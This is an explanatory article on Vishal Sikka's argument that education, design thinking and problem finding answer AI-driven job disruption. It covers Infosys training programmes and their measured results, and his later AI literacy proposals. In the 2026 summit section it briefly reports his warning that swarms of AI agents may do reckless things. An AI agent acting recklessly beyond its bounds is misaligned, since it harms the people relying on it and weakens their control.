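# Vishal Sikka on AI education and design thinking for the workforce

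## Why does Vishal Sikka see education as the main answer to AI disruption?

Vishal Sikka (born 1967) is an Indian-American computer scientist and businessman who has argued for more than a decade that societies should respond to the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) chiefly by changing what they teach. He holds a Stanford doctorate in computer science with a focus on AI. According to Oracle's official biography, *Vishal Sikka*, he worked at the German software company SAP from 2002 to 2014, the last four years on its executive board, and then ran Infosys, one of India's largest IT services companies, until 2017. He then founded Vianai, which sells AI software to businesses. In June 2026 he launched Hang Ten Systems, whose early customers include Siemens Energy and the healthcare group Fresenius, according to Business Today's *It is time to ride this wave* (2026).

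Sikka's argument took shape at Infosys, an IT services company. Such companies build, run and maintain other companies' software. They traditionally charge for the number of people they supply, so their revenue grows about as fast as their headcount. Nellis reported in *Moving Up the Labor Value Chain* that around the time Sikka took over, Infosys had 182,000 employees and $8.2 billion in revenue, or about $45,000 per employee.

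In a February 2016 talk to investors, transcribed in Infosys' *Automation and Future of IT Services*, Sikka explained why IT services businesses felt automation early. Around the turn of the century, clients learned that staff in India could do a job as well as staff at home for much less money, and the work quickly moved there. Automation repeats this shift, with software replacing the cheaper staff. A large company, he said, typically employed hundreds of people to look after its file systems, databases and networks. At Facebook, by estimates he had seen, one person looked after 20,000 servers, or more exactly the software that managed them.

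Another reason, which Sikka did not spell out, is that clients have to specify work before sending it to a contractor overseas, and a well-specified task is easier to turn into a program. The top Indian companies still earned about two-thirds of their revenue from services that had become commodities, according to International Business Times' *Infosys CEO*, a report from Sikka's fourth month in the job. In December 2026, Infosys founder Narayana Murthy said in IANS's *We need to turn AI from a job eliminator into a job* (2026) that AI is increasingly replacing the routine coding, testing and documentation that made up much of the industry's work.

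### From automation to the classroom

Across talks, essays and interviews, most of them between 2014 and 2018, Sikka argued that machines will take over whatever work people can state precisely, leaving people the job of finding and stating the problem. In his view, schools do not teach that job, though nearly everyone could learn it, so automation's effect on employment depends on whether enough people learn it in time.

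In *Why technology actually makes us more human*, an essay for the World Economic Forum's January 2015 meeting in Davos, Sikka wrote that technology would relieve people of repetitive tasks that someone can model and "precisely formulate". By February 2016 he was saying more bluntly that machines were already taking over work that is easy to describe, and that nothing would stop this. He reasoned that nobody can automate a task without a model of it, and that a model is limited by its builder's understanding. Situations that no one has modelled keep arising, and those still need people.

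This means the boundary between human and machine work moves, and machines may be able to do more than the word "describe" implies. Sikka himself pointed to this difficulty in a 2018 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the online journal of the Wharton business school. He said that deep neural networks, programs that learn patterns from large numbers of examples, could by then do many "one-second tasks" better than people, a phrase he borrowed from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. One such task is spotting a cat in a picture. Hardly anyone can write down the rules for recognising a cat, but a network can learn them from labelled pictures, so machines can take over a task that no one has ever described.

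Sikka reserves for people the work of problem finding, which means noticing and stating a problem that nobody has yet set. In January 2015 he told the journalists Mishra and Punit, in *We are not thinking about layoffs at all*, that problem solving would become more automated, while problem finding was where Infosys could still "deliver a lot of value". He had a commercial motive for saying so. He told analysts that clients gave Indian companies top marks for quality and for their response in a crisis, but low marks for speaking up, and thought of them as "beautiful followers of orders".

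*When Blood is Sikka than Water*, an interview with the outsourcing analyst Fersht, gives a small example. A customer wanted advice on "touch-free" invoicing, in which no employee has to handle the invoice, and was looking at the 40 percent of its invoices already processed that way. Sikka replied that the real question was the other 60 percent.

Sikka's fullest example is a workshop at the Infosys office in Palo Alto, where a very large consumer products company, famous for chocolate among other things, discussed how to deal with the "demonization of sugar". Sikka told HfS Research in *Visualizing Vishal's first year at Infy* (July 2015) that no software company sells a package for that, and that no best practice exists because a best practice is by definition an answer to a known problem. The company had a worry but had not yet defined a problem that anyone could work on. The problem might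 be recipes, portion sizes or what parents believe about a brand, and each would require a different team to do different work. Choosing among them is the part of the work Sikka means. He did not tell his interviewer what the workshop concluded, so the example illustrates his idea but doesn't test it.

Sikka prescribed design thinking for this, an approach to innovation that starts from users' needs, defines the problem, and then improves solutions by building and testing rough versions. He called it "a methodology for problem finding", and Infosys taught it as a sequence of five steps beginning with empathy. In the February 2016 talk, he also gave its checklist for a successful product, which has to be desirable (people want it), feasible (engineers can build it well) and viable (the economics work for buyer and seller). A sugarless chocolate bar that a factory can make cheaply but nobody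 wants to eat is feasible but not desirable. If the team had talked to customers first, it might have found a better problem to solve than how to remove the sugar.

Sikka blames school for how few people do this already. He told Mishra and Punit that pupils learn things because they need the grade, and that nobody shows them how to frame and feed their own curiosity. His seven-year-old son had asked him for the biggest number, and another time woke up and asked whether anything was bigger than infinity. Sikka said children are this curious until the age of seven to nine, when the educational system bogs them down. A year later, in an essay for the London newspaper City AM, *Davos 2016* (2016), he complained of an educational system more than 300 years old that rewards memorising over curiosity and getting things right over learning from failure. He wanted schools to teach the ability to learn.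 But he also thought that Indian education equips people very well to solve a problem once someone has found it, so he wanted to add to that training rather than scrap it.

The evidence here is limited to one man's childhood and one man's son, and the evidence that nearly everyone can learn problem finding is about as thin. In the 2015 Davos essay, Sikka wrote of "ordinary people tapping into their inborn creativity" and compared the computer to the charkha, the spinning wheel with which Gandhi turned a movement of the educated few into one that anybody could join. He also adopted Alan Kay and Steve Jobs's image of the computer as a bicycle for the mind, because a bicycle adds to the rider's strength while still using it. He usually calls this "amplification", meaning technology that extends what a person can do instead of replacing the person. In the City AM essay he went further, citing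 the education researcher Sugata Mitra for the view that children who have computers need little more than encouragement to organise their own learning.

Sikka was more careful when he spoke about adults. He told investors in 2016 that one day of design thinking cannot make anyone a designer, but it can "turn on a switch" that leads people to ask why work is done a certain way. By then Infosys had put tens of thousands of employees through such training. Sikka said he had recently asked a hall of new trainees whether they could all be innovators, and none of them hesitated. Their response is evidence of confidence, but much of his argument depends on whether they then find problems that clients will pay to have solved.

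Sikka drew this conclusion at the same talk, when an audience member pointed out that automation removes the junior roles on which IT services careers are built and asked what would happen to the employees. Sikka said he had probably heard the question 200 times in twelve months. He answered that everything depended on whether companies like his could teach their people the "skills that will be relevant tomorrow". He saw no problem if people can acquire the skills they will need two, five or ten years out, but said that if they cannot, "then we have a serious problem".

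He gave the same answer in public the following January, in a Davos session summarised in the World Economic Forum's *Preparing for Fourth Industrial Revolution Requires Deeper Commitments to Education* (2017). "Education and entrepreneurship are the answers," he said, adding that nobody had been doing enough of either and warning of "a bigger society of have-nots".

Stated as a conditional, the argument is more cautious than Sikka's usual optimism because it allows for a bad outcome. But it treats a shortage of skills as the only risk. It assumes that jobs will exist for people who retrain, and that machines won't take over the work of finding problems. If either assumption is wrong, a country could teach everyone well and still have serious unemployment.

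### An adviser with no topic to give

Sikka traces his interest in problem finding to his first weeks as a doctoral student at Stanford. He told HfS Research that he had learned to do what he was told while growing up in India, and that he still had the habit after a bachelor's degree at Syracuse University in New York. When he asked his adviser at Stanford what to work on, the adviser said, "I have no idea." Sikka protested that supplying a problem was the adviser's job. He learned that he had to find one himself. The faculty would decide whether it was good enough, and after he solved it, they would judge the solution. A research associate then told him about a student called Andrew, who was in his seventh year and still had no topic.

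Soon afterwards, Sikka heard a lecture by John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s. McCarthy said that articulating a problem is half the solution. When Sikka asked what he meant, McCarthy explained it in terms of search, the branch of AI in which a program looks through possible sequences of steps for one that reaches a goal. He said that if you frame the problem well, you already have an idea of how the solution will go.

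A familiar puzzle shows how much the framing of a problem can matter. The task is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. A program that tries out placements faces an enormous number of them, but considering the colours of the squares makes the search unnecessary. Every domino covers one black square and one white, while the two missing corners have the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no arrangement can work.

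Robert Floyd, another Stanford professor and a Turing Award winner, told Sikka that McCarthy was right but had stopped too soon. Floyd would state a problem, solve it, and then try to state it better now that he knew a solution. He then solved the new version, and repeated the process until he could no longer improve the result. According to Sikka, the algorithm named after Floyd, which finds the shortest routes between all the points in a network, was Floyd's seventh attempt at the problem.

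Floyd's habit fits Sikka's later argument less well than McCarthy's remark does. If the best statement of a problem appears only after several rounds of solving it, then finding and solving problems are one activity, and it is hard to have machines solve problems while people find them. Whoever is solving a problem is also best placed to notice that the question is wrong.

Sikka found his thesis topic within a year, using a method anybody could copy. He had noticed that doctoral theses tend to end with a list of what the author left undone. Karen Myers, whose thesis he admired, had named three things her approach could not do. He proposed to find an approach without those three weaknesses, and his adviser agreed. His dissertation dealt with combining many narrow, specialised reasoning procedures into one general reasoning system. One of his projects also took him to Stanford's Center for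 Design Research, which he describes as a precursor of the d.school, the design institute whose teachers he later brought to Infosys. His story somewhat supports the view that people can learn problem finding, since he describes a technique of reading closely and looking for stated limits, although he was already good enough to enter Stanford's doctoral programme.

Sikka was still discussing this theme in December 2016, when he defined innovation as "the act of seeing something that is not there" in a graduation speech at the University of Queensland. Scroll.in's *When (ex-)Infosys CEO Vishal Sikka spoke on AI, learning, jobs* summarised the speech.

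### Wheat, old jobs and reading

Sikka uses India's Green Revolution to show that a society can absorb a powerful technology quickly. He was four during the 1971 war that created Bangladesh, and he remembers his parents worrying about a ship with American wheat that could not come to shore. The biologist Paul Ehrlich had predicted mass starvation in India. But the agronomist Norman Borlaug developed disease-resistant, high-yield wheat, government programmes taught farmers to grow it, and within a generation Indian harvests had grown faster than the population. India now exports wheat and rice. Sikka told this story in the 2015 essay and again to the investors in 2016. IANS's *India can empower billion entrepreneurs through responsible AI* (2026) reported that he was still citing food security as a precedent for AI at a Delhi summit in February 2026.

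The comparison works well for one part of his case, because new seed was of little use to farmers who did not know how to grow it, and many did learn. It is weaker for employment. A hungry country could use every extra tonne of grain, but Infosys had no guarantee of similar demand for its projects. In the same 2016 talk, Sikka told investors that each project would need fewer people, with software making up the difference. Total employment would then hold up only if the number of projects grew fast enough. He expected it would, because projects would cost less and the company would have staff free to take on more of them.

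He also points to the long record of new jobs replacing old ones. He guessed that the room he was speaking in had taken 10 to 15 people and a lot of machinery to build. A century earlier it would have taken 500 or 600 people, if they could have built it at all, yet unemployment had not risen. He said a Deloitte study of 140 years of jobs came to the same conclusion. He also cited a recent newspaper headline about a shortage of e-commerce delivery workers, a job that readers twenty years earlier would not have understood.

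A record of that length is good evidence that economies as a whole adjust, but poor evidence of how a particular 45-year-old tester or programmer will fare during the adjustment. Sikka effectively concedes this by adding the condition that people be taught in time. The delivery workers are also an odd example, because their job is new but doesn't require a course in problem finding.

Sikka's comparison of computing with reading bears most directly on schools. He told Knowledge at Wharton in 2018 that about 6 percent of the world's people could read and write in the dark ages, a figure his wife Vandana had found while running the Infosys Foundation's American arm. At the time of the interview, about half a percent could program a computer. Literacy had risen to nearly 90 percent, and although few readers become novelists or journalists, all of them can use the skill. He wanted the same for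 computing, "especially now with AI".

This is a helpful statement of the goal because it separates basic competence for everybody from the training of specialists. The timescale is less encouraging, because mass literacy took centuries and required a school system in every country, while the people Sikka had in mind in 2016 needed new skills within about ten years.

### What young people told Infosys

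In January 2016 Sikka also had survey figures from a poll that Infosys had commissioned from the research agency Future Foundation. The agency polled 8,700 people aged 16 to 25 in four emerging economies (India, China, Brazil and South Africa) and five developed ones (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Australia). It questioned 1,000 in each country except South Africa, where it questioned 700. The table gives some of the results from Infosys' announcement, *Young Workers Optimistic About Careers, Positive About Technology* (2016).

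| What respondents said | Share agreeing |
|---|---|
| Computer science subjects are key to education | India 74%, China 71%, France 60%, UK 59% |
| My academic education was very or quite old-fashioned | US 45%, China 37% |
| I had to teach myself new skills to do my job | UK and Australia 77%, India 66% |
| I would retrain completely if required | Brazil 78%, China 65% |
| My job prospects are worse than my parents' generation's | France 76%, India 49% |
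| I have technology skills (men / women) | India 81% / 70%, US 51% / 42%, UK 62% / 33% |

In the City AM essay, Sikka added that 40 percent expected a machine to be able to do their job within ten years, and that nearly half of those in Western countries felt their education had not prepared them for working life. He also wrote that nearly 80 percent had needed skills they did not learn at school, which matches the British and Australian figures and is well above the Indian one.

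All of these answers are opinions, as Infosys acknowledged in its full report. *Amplifying human potential* was meant to bring young people's views into a debate that leaders usually conduct among themselves. The answers are useful as evidence of mood, and the willingness to retrain is striking. But the agency did not compare people with different kinds of schooling or follow anyone into work to see who kept a job, so the figures don't show whether a different education would have served these people better. The figures also have little to do with problem finding. The announcement lists communication, learning on the job and problem solving among the abilities that respondents rated well above academic achievement, but Sikka expected machines to take over problem solving.

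## What did Infosys teach its employees, and what came of it?

Infosys began teaching design thinking in October 2014, two months after Sikka became chief executive. It first sent some of its trainers to the d.school at Stanford. Faculty from the d.school then travelled to the company's training campus in Mysore, in southern India, and started teaching employees there. Sikka told HfS Research that people spent one or two days together building things, rather than just watching a video.

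The course came in several versions. New graduates took a full day of it during their initial training in Mysore, where 8,500 trainees were staying in February 2016. Infosys prepared a version for project managers about using the method on contracts already under way. Six board members, including the chairman, took "immersion sessions" that covered design thinking along with industry and technology trends, according to Business Today's *Infosys trains one lakh employees on design thinking* (2016; a lakh is 100,000). The top 200 executives had a much longer leadership programme, run with Stanford's business, engineering and design schools, which took two and a half weeks spread over a year, as Sikka told investors in Infosys' *Investor Conference* (2017).

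By July 2015, 36,000 employees had taken the course. The total passed 73,000 in January 2016, according to Infosys (2016), and 80,000 a month later. It reached about 100,000 that September. By the end of March 2017 it was 134,738, when Infosys had just over 200,000 staff (Infosys, 2017). In 2018, Sikka put the total at 150,000. That is possible if classes continued until he left in August 2017, but the last annual report of his tenure, *Annual Report 2016-17* (Infosys, 2017), gives just over 135,000.

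All these numbers measure attendance, mostly at a course that lasted a day or two. They don't show how much people remembered or used six months later. A running total may also include people who have since left, and about 15 percent of the parent company's staff left in the year to March 2017.

Infosys taught AI to far fewer people than design thinking, but for longer. By February 2016, about 2,000 employees had taken an AI class that lasted roughly three weeks. That is about 30,000 working days in total, compared with 80,000 to 160,000 for the 80,000 people who had spent one or two days on design thinking. In the 2017 annual report, Sikka wrote that new programmes in AI and machine learning had reached just over 1,300 employees, with several thousand more to follow in the coming year. Most of his staff had a short introduction to finding problems through design thinking, but no comparable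 training in AI, the technology he expected to solve them.

### A client's data warehouse

After the course, employees went back to projects whose contracts specified what they had to deliver. With Zero Distance, launched in March 2015, Sikka asked every project team to propose an innovation beyond its contract.

The idea grew out of a client survey that Sikka received soon after he started. He spent a month reading every comment and found the results "incredibly depressing". Clients' main complaint was the familiar one that Infosys waited to be told what to do.

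In January 2015, Sikka reviewed the work of a team that had built a data warehouse, a central store of business records, for a very large company. When he asked when it would go live, the team said it had been live for three months and they were running it themselves. About 75 percent of the client's revenue was flowing through the system. Since the team saw the figures before the client did, Sikka asked whether they had told the client what they could see, or forecast its revenue for the next week, month or quarter. "This thought had not occurred to anybody," he told investors the following year. He had seven or eight such experiences before he settled on Zero Distance.

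A revenue forecast would probably have passed the three tests Infosys taught. It was desirable because the client's managers would want one, and feasible because the team already had the data. It was viable because Infosys was already running the system, so the extra cost would be small. The story is a clearer case of problem finding than the chocolate workshop, because the missing idea is easy to see. But Sikka did not tell the investors whether the client ever received a forecast or already had a good one.

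The story also raises a doubt about the course. These employees could build and run a system that handled most of a huge company's revenue, so they probably could have thought of making a forecast. They seem to have lacked a reason to, since their contract covered only a warehouse. If so, regularly requiring employees to propose ideas might do more than a day of instruction.

Sikka wrote a five-point template for the new programme, tried it on 1,000 projects in March 2015, and extended it to the whole company at the end of April. By February 2016, Infosys had about 8,790 projects under its own project managers, and every one that had run for at least six weeks had a Zero Distance idea. The count left out contracts where Infosys only supplied staff to work under the client's direction. Sikka said that 90,000 people had taken part, and that the average project manager was about 31.

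Full coverage is less impressive than it sounds, because the programme required every manager to submit an idea, whatever its quality. Sikka read the ideas on long flights and told investors that they were "usually not that great", although he found it inspiring to see thousands of them. A year later he still described most of them as "quite incremental". By then he was pushing teams towards bigger ideas with a scale of crawling, walking, running and flying, taken from a line by Martin Luther King.

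By March 2017 the programme had produced more than 15,000 ideas, and Infosys had implemented just over 2,000, or about 13 percent. Implementation is a stricter measure than coverage, because somebody had to do the work and a client had to accept it. The IT project manager at one client, Aon Affinity, part of the insurance broker Aon, said that a Zero Distance idea had cut the time one business unit needed for renewals by 80 percent. Infosys also partly automated some finance tasks, cutting the time they took from a whole day to 90 minutes.

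Those are real savings, and the idea for the renewals came from Infosys. But Aon's staff presumably already knew that their renewals were slow, so this was closer to solving a familiar problem than to finding a new one. Infosys' other named example was Colony Brands, a catalogue retailer that was moving its mainframe applications to Amazon's cloud. The project, as the client described it, is hard to distinguish from an ordinary contract. A project in Infosys' *Annual Report 2015-16* (2016) is closer to what Sikka wanted. The team analysed consumers' social media posts and used the findings to help a retailer plan a product launch.

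### Happy trainees and a sceptical analyst

When the number of trainees reached 25,000, about half of them new graduates, Infosys sent them three questions, including how they now brought design thinking to their work and what it had changed. Sikka found the answers moving. One reply he recalled from senior staff was "I forgot that I had a brain," and a new graduate reported that he had repaired his mother's sofa. Sikka concluded that the course was changing how people lived as well as how they worked.

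The answers are weak evidence of that, because employees were telling their employer about a programme the chief executive was known to love, and asking what the course has changed assumes it changed something. The answers do suggest that people enjoyed it, which matters if a company wants them to keep learning.

Some business measures improved as well. By early 2017 client satisfaction was at its highest in the survey's 12 years, and the score among clients' top executives had risen by 22 points. Staff turnover fell from 23.4 percent in the quarter when Sikka joined to just under 15 percent. Infosys partly credited Zero Distance for keeping people, but other changes it made over the same period may also have persuaded them to stay. It changed its performance reviews, introduced stock awards for its best performers, and opened an internal marketplace where employees between projects could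 take short jobs.

One of the few measured results of any Infosys training in these years comes from a data science class in Mysore. The rate of code issues was 28 percent for trainees working alone and 12 percent for groups of ten. This result is about teamwork, and part of the gain may come from ten people checking each other's code.

Infosys introduced both programmes in stages, so it could have learned more about their effects. For some weeks in the spring of 2015, 1,000 projects had Zero Distance while thousands of others did not. For more than a year, some teams had taken the design-thinking course while others were still waiting. The company could have compared client scores or contract renewals for teams with and without each programme, ideally after choosing at random who went first. No such comparison is known, so nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

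In November 2014 Frederic Giron, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, wrote to IBTimes that Sikka's vision was right and that Infosys had the facilities to train its whole workforce. He called the training an interesting idea, but thought it would be "far from enough to actually change the mindset and culture". In February 2016 an investor from Tata also asked whether a company built on standard processes could change quickly enough. Sikka said he was "extremely comfortable" about that, and in the same answer said that a day's training can "turn on a switch".

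Giron's and Sikka's positions are closer than they look. Giron doubted that training would be enough, and most of Sikka's answer to the investor was about Zero Distance, which changed what managers had to do on each project. The results by 2017 partly support both of them. Teams did start proposing improvements that nobody had ordered, which fits Sikka's switch. But most of the proposals were small, as one would expect if habits had changed more than the culture had.

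Sikka said in 2017 that teaching design thinking on a massive scale had been "surprisingly easy", but that it had been much harder to get people to accept software that automated their own work and to stop doing it by hand. This is awkward for a strategy based on education, because a course could not supply that willingness.

### Twenty billion dollars by 2020

Sikka set Infosys three targets for 2020: $20 billion in revenue, an operating margin of 30 percent, and revenue per employee of $80,000, up from roughly $50,000 in February 2016. Meeting the revenue targets would take 250,000 employees, compared with 400,000 at $50,000 each. The plan therefore relied on software and more valuable work to make up for the 150,000 additional people Infosys would otherwise have needed. Infosys had about 193,000 employees at the start of 2016, so on these numbers it could automate heavily, double its revenue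 and still add more than 50,000 jobs.

The table compares the targets with the results. For the year to March 2020, revenue per employee comes from Deccan Herald and the other figures come from Infosys (2020). For the year to March 2026, revenue and margin come from Infosys' *Revenue crosses $20 billion mark with resilient growth of 3.1%* (2026), and headcount from Business Today's *Infosys headcount falls by over 8,400 in Q4, workforce at 328,594* (2026).

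| | Target for 2020 | Year to March 2020 | Year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20 billion | $12.8 billion | $20.2 billion |
| Operating margin | 30% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Revenue per employee | $80,000 | about $54,000 | about $61,300 |
| Employees | 250,000 (implied) | about 237,000 (implied) | 328,594 |

Infosys missed all three targets. It reached $20 billion in revenue six years late, with nearly 79,000 more people than the plan implied and a margin almost ten points below target. Since early 2016, revenue per employee has grown about 2 percent a year, before adjusting for inflation. Most of the company's growth has still come from adding people, the model Sikka wanted to leave behind.

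Sikka anticipated the miss, telling investors in February 2017 that revenue per employee was lower than when he had started, though it had begun to recover. Infosys calculates this figure per full-time employee, so it can differ from revenue divided by headcount. Two months later, in Infosys' *Press Call Q4 FY 2017 Results* (2017), a reporter asked whether he was still committed to the $20 billion goal, the eighth time he had been asked that day. He said it was now "incredibly difficult" but kept it as an aspiration, calling it a "framing of the problem".

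None of this shows that the training failed. Revenue per employee also depends on prices, which clients were pushing down, and that could have hidden any gain from good training. It depends on automation too, which in the year to March 2017 did work that would have taken about 11,000 full-time employees. Automation could have raised revenue per employee even if the training was useless. Infosys' consulting business was also struggling, the industry faced fewer new deals and possible changes to American visa rules, and Sikka left well before the deadline.

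Revenue per employee also depends on the mix of products. In April 2017 Sikka said that the newer software products were earning more than $125,000 per employee, over twice the company average. But software other than Finacle, Infosys' long-established banking product, was bringing in only about $60 million a quarter, a little over 2 percent of revenue. Selling more of this software would have raised the average regardless of what employees had learned in Mysore.

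That February, Sikka told investors that if software lets three people do the work of ten, whoever owns the software captures the value of the other seven. He said that if a company relied on education alone, its new skills would also "become commoditized over time", because competitors can teach them too. This is an important qualification to his case for education, since a worker who retrains faces the same competition from everyone else who has retrained, and most workers don't own any software.

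### After Sikka

Sikka resigned in August 2017, and Infosys shares fell by as much as 7.6 percent on the news, according to Fortune (2017). Salil Parekh took over the following year. He moved the company away from Sikka's mix of products and services towards digital services that did not depend on any particular technology, and HFS Research wondered what would happen to the software Infosys had invested in. Infosys still uses some of Sikka's language in its 2026 results, where it describes its employees as people who "work to amplify human potential".

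Infosys still retrains employees in large numbers, now with an emphasis on AI. In its *AI Revenues at 8.2% in Q1* (2026), the company promised to keep reskilling employees "across levels". According to Kanchwala's *Infosys Plans To Move Up To One-Third Of Its Workforce*, it plans to move between a quarter and a third of its workforce into specialist AI roles through new positions, hiring and training. That would be roughly 83,000 to 111,000 people, based on the 332,542 employees reported for the end of September in EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026). Infosys is also working with the maker of the coding tool Cursor to give more than 100,000 of its software engineers AI agents that write code.

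Parekh expects to need them soon. AI services bring in just over 8 percent of revenue, and in October 2026 he said they could make up almost half of the company's work within two to three years, according to Rediff's *Infosys CEO Predicts AI Will Drive Half Of Company's Work* (2026). Infosys is hiring graduates and training them in AI for this work, but at the end of September it had only 551 more employees in total than a year earlier.

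## What has Sikka proposed about teaching AI since he left Infosys?

When Sikka resigned from Infosys in August 2017, he no longer had its training campus or its roughly 200,000 employees to teach, but he now wanted to reach more than a billion people. Infosys had taught design thinking to many people and AI to few, and Sikka now wanted almost everyone to learn about AI.

He taught two AI classes in 2018, one in California and one in China. That February he complained to Knowledge at Wharton that the development of AI was "asymmetric", because a few companies had most of the data and most of the experts. He cited research sponsored by the Chinese internet company Tencent, which put the world's machine-learning engineers at about 300,000, and said that millions were needed. He admired the online courses on Udacity and Coursera, including a class on self-driving cars with thousands of students,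 but called all this "not nearly enough". He saw this as "a problem of scaling the educational infrastructure".

Sikka wanted to solve both the shortage of engineers and the public's lack of understanding of AI. A few million new engineers would solve only the shortage. In the same interview, he expressed hope that a billion or more people would be able to "work with, even build" systems that use AI.

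He also asked for two things that schools cannot supply, wider access to data and AI systems that can explain themselves. He thought governments would have to step in to widen access to data. He compared software unfavourably with buildings, whose plans show an investigator what went wrong, and was surprised that some people in Silicon Valley resisted the European Union's demand for explainable AI. Both requests support the teaching plan, since newly trained engineers can build little without data and students learn less from a system they cannot inspect.

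Sikka was particularly worried about India, because so many of its people work in services that software can automate. He said he had been astounded to find people with engineering degrees driving Uber and Ola cabs in Bangalore. More of the same schooling would not have helped them. He proposed training "massive numbers of people" in newer technologies.

### A billion people in India

In August 2019, Sikka presented his ideas to NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, at Prime Minister Narendra Modi's request. Representatives of about 20 ministries attended. He described the meeting a month later in an interview with the news agency PTI, which Republic World (2019) and Deccan Herald carried.

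Sikka said that AI would be "a very, very big disruptor" of Indian society over the next 20 to 25 years, and that the job losses seen so far were just the beginning. He said India faced "massive disruption" if it did nothing, but could overtake other countries and lead the world in AI skill if it taught AI to more than a billion people.

Sikka's most concrete suggestion was a countrywide programme modelled on digital classrooms. Modi had told him, half joking, that children in such classrooms became so absorbed that they forgot to eat lunch. That is encouraging, but someone still has to decide what children should learn about AI.

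The same month, Sikka explained more clearly to Knowledge at Wharton who needs to know what about AI. The table lists his goals alongside his estimates of how many people had each skill at the time.

| What people can do | Sikka's figure in 2019 | Goal or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bring basic AI into whatever they do | billions | goal |
| Build AI systems | tens of millions | goal |
| Program a computer | about 35 million | estimate |
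| Build machine-learning applications | about 300,000 | estimate |
| Explain how particular algorithms work | about 20,000 | estimate |

Sikka's goal for builders is about as large as the number of programmers in the world. He could therefore reach much of it by teaching AI to people who already write software, which their employers have a reason to pay for. But most of the billions he also wants to reach don't program, many are still at school, and no employer will train them.

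Sikka did not always distinguish between these groups. In the PTI interview he spoke of bringing "the ability to build AI systems" to a billion-plus Indians, which would mean that most of the country could build AI. The figures he gave Knowledge at Wharton are more plausible and fit better with his earlier comparison between computing and reading.

Sikka has since paid more attention to people with the most advanced AI skills. In January 2026 he said that only about 25,000 people in the world could create the most advanced models, according to Motilal Oswal's *India needs homegrown AI foundational models, says Vishal Sikka* (2026). He wanted India to build its own models rather than passively consume foreign ones, and called for a summit to spread AI skills. A country could pursue building its own models with a few thousand specialists, even if everyone else knew little about AI.

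### Vianai's part in the plan

Sikka blamed the shortage of AI builders partly on their tools, which he found dense and complicated. In September 2019 he launched Vianai with $50 million to offer a simpler platform, on which an AI system would take a few dozen lines of code instead of thousands. People would learn by experimenting with the system and looking at what was happening inside it. He also wanted business staff and engineers to work together so that they built systems for problems they clearly understood.

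He accepted that deep neural networks are opaque by nature. The platform could only make the system around the network easier to explore. For example, one of Vianai's first projects was to identify failing transactions at a large bank. A tool of this kind might let the bank's staff change one detail of a payment and see how the prediction changed. They would learn something useful about the system, but they still could not extract a rule from the network.

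In 2018 Sikka had warned about the automated machine-learning tools that big technology companies were building, because a tool that makes AI easier to use can also hide how it works. His own platform ran the same risk. A student who writes 30 lines of code instead of 3,000 has fewer chances to make mistakes but also sees less of how the system works, unless the platform lets the student inspect what those 30 lines run.

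In 2019 Sikka called education a key part of Vianai's work but said the company had not started on it because it was still building the platform. He had begun giving master classes to some clients. It is unclear whether a wider programme followed. According to Telecomlive's *TCS partners with AI firm Vianai Systems, founded by Vishal Sikka*, the IT services company TCS agreed to offer its customers Vianai's hila software, which lets senior executives ask questions about their company's data. That may help executives use AI, but executives are a tiny part of the public Sikka had in mind.

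Sikka's newest company, Hang Ten Systems, which he launched in 2026, has even less to do with teaching. It uses AI agents to help build and manage software for clients, and has raised $32 million, Channel Dive reported. Clients that buy this service need fewer people who can build software themselves, so the shortage of such people matters less to them.

### A service rebuilt in 14 days

By 2026 anyone who could type a question could use AI, and Sikka's talks focused more on judgement than on access. He made this case on 19 February at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi, in a speech that Digital Watch transcribed in *Keynote-Vishal Sikka* (2026).

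He began with a friend from his student days at Stanford who runs a large public service on the internet. Fifteen first-rate engineers had built it over nine months. The friend recently rebuilt it alone in 14 days with an AI coding tool, which Sikka called an improvement of more than 250 times. The arithmetic works, since fifteen people for nine months comes to about 4,100 days, or some 290 times 14. (Lokmat Times' *Being effective with AI requires understanding its limitations* (2026) has him saying four days, but that would make the gain about a thousandfold.)

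However, the friend had a finished service to copy, while the original engineers had to work out what it should do. A working service is about as precise a description of a task as possible, so the story fits Sikka's old claim that machines will take over whatever people can describe. It is much weaker evidence of how fast one person could have invented the service.

Sikka's other example was a home goods distributor. After one of its main suppliers closed its factories in one country, the distributor ran simulations with Vianai's product and decided within days to leave that country. The distributor told Sikka that the decision would once have taken a year and a team of consultants. Sikka did not say whether it turned out well.

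Sikka admitted that his friend is "a genius" and that not everyone gets such gains. The distributor presumably knew his trade well. Both stories are about people who could already judge whether the AI's work was good, so they are little guide to what a beginner would gain from a short course.

Sikka's second point was that using AI well requires knowing its limits and how to work around them. The day before, in a session reported in Business Today's *AI Is Just A Tool, Not A Friend* (2026), he had warned against relying blindly on its output. This is close to what educators call AI literacy, which means understanding enough about how AI works and where it fails to use it well and judge its output. He also hinted at how people acquire it when he quoted a Sanskrit verse to the effect that book learning is no help in the face of death, and said that wisdom comes "from living, from doing". A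 course based on this idea would have students use AI on real work and find its mistakes themselves.

He then urged India to "leapfrog" today's AI. He said that current models make things up, understand the physical world poorly and use too much energy, and that nobody yet knows how to stop swarms of AI agents from doing reckless things. He compared a 720-megawatt data centre going up in California with the human brain, which runs on 15 to 20 watts. The data centre would draw as much power as some 36 million brains, although it would also serve many people at once. If Sikka is right that better systems will replace today's, a course built around the tools of 2026 will soon be out of date, and students would do better to learn the principles behind those tools.

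### What a language model cannot compute

Sikka has most closely studied the mathematical limits of language models. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025), a paper he wrote with Varin Sikka of Stanford, argues that some tasks are too long for a language model to carry out or check.

A language model reads a prompt as a string of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. For each new token, it compares the tokens it has so far with one another. This takes roughly N² × d operations, where N is the number of tokens and d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each one. The number of operations doesn't depend on how hard the question is. On a small model from Meta, every 17-token prompt took 109,243,372,873 operations, whether the task was to explain renewable energy or solve an equation.

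If a task needs more steps than that, the model cannot have carried them all out, so a correct answer would be luck. For the general case, the paper relies on a theorem, proved by Hartmanis and Stearns in 1965, that some problems can be solved in a given amount of time but not in substantially less. A second model checking the first has the same limit. To confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest by comparing it with every other route, it would have to examine about 10^17 of them.

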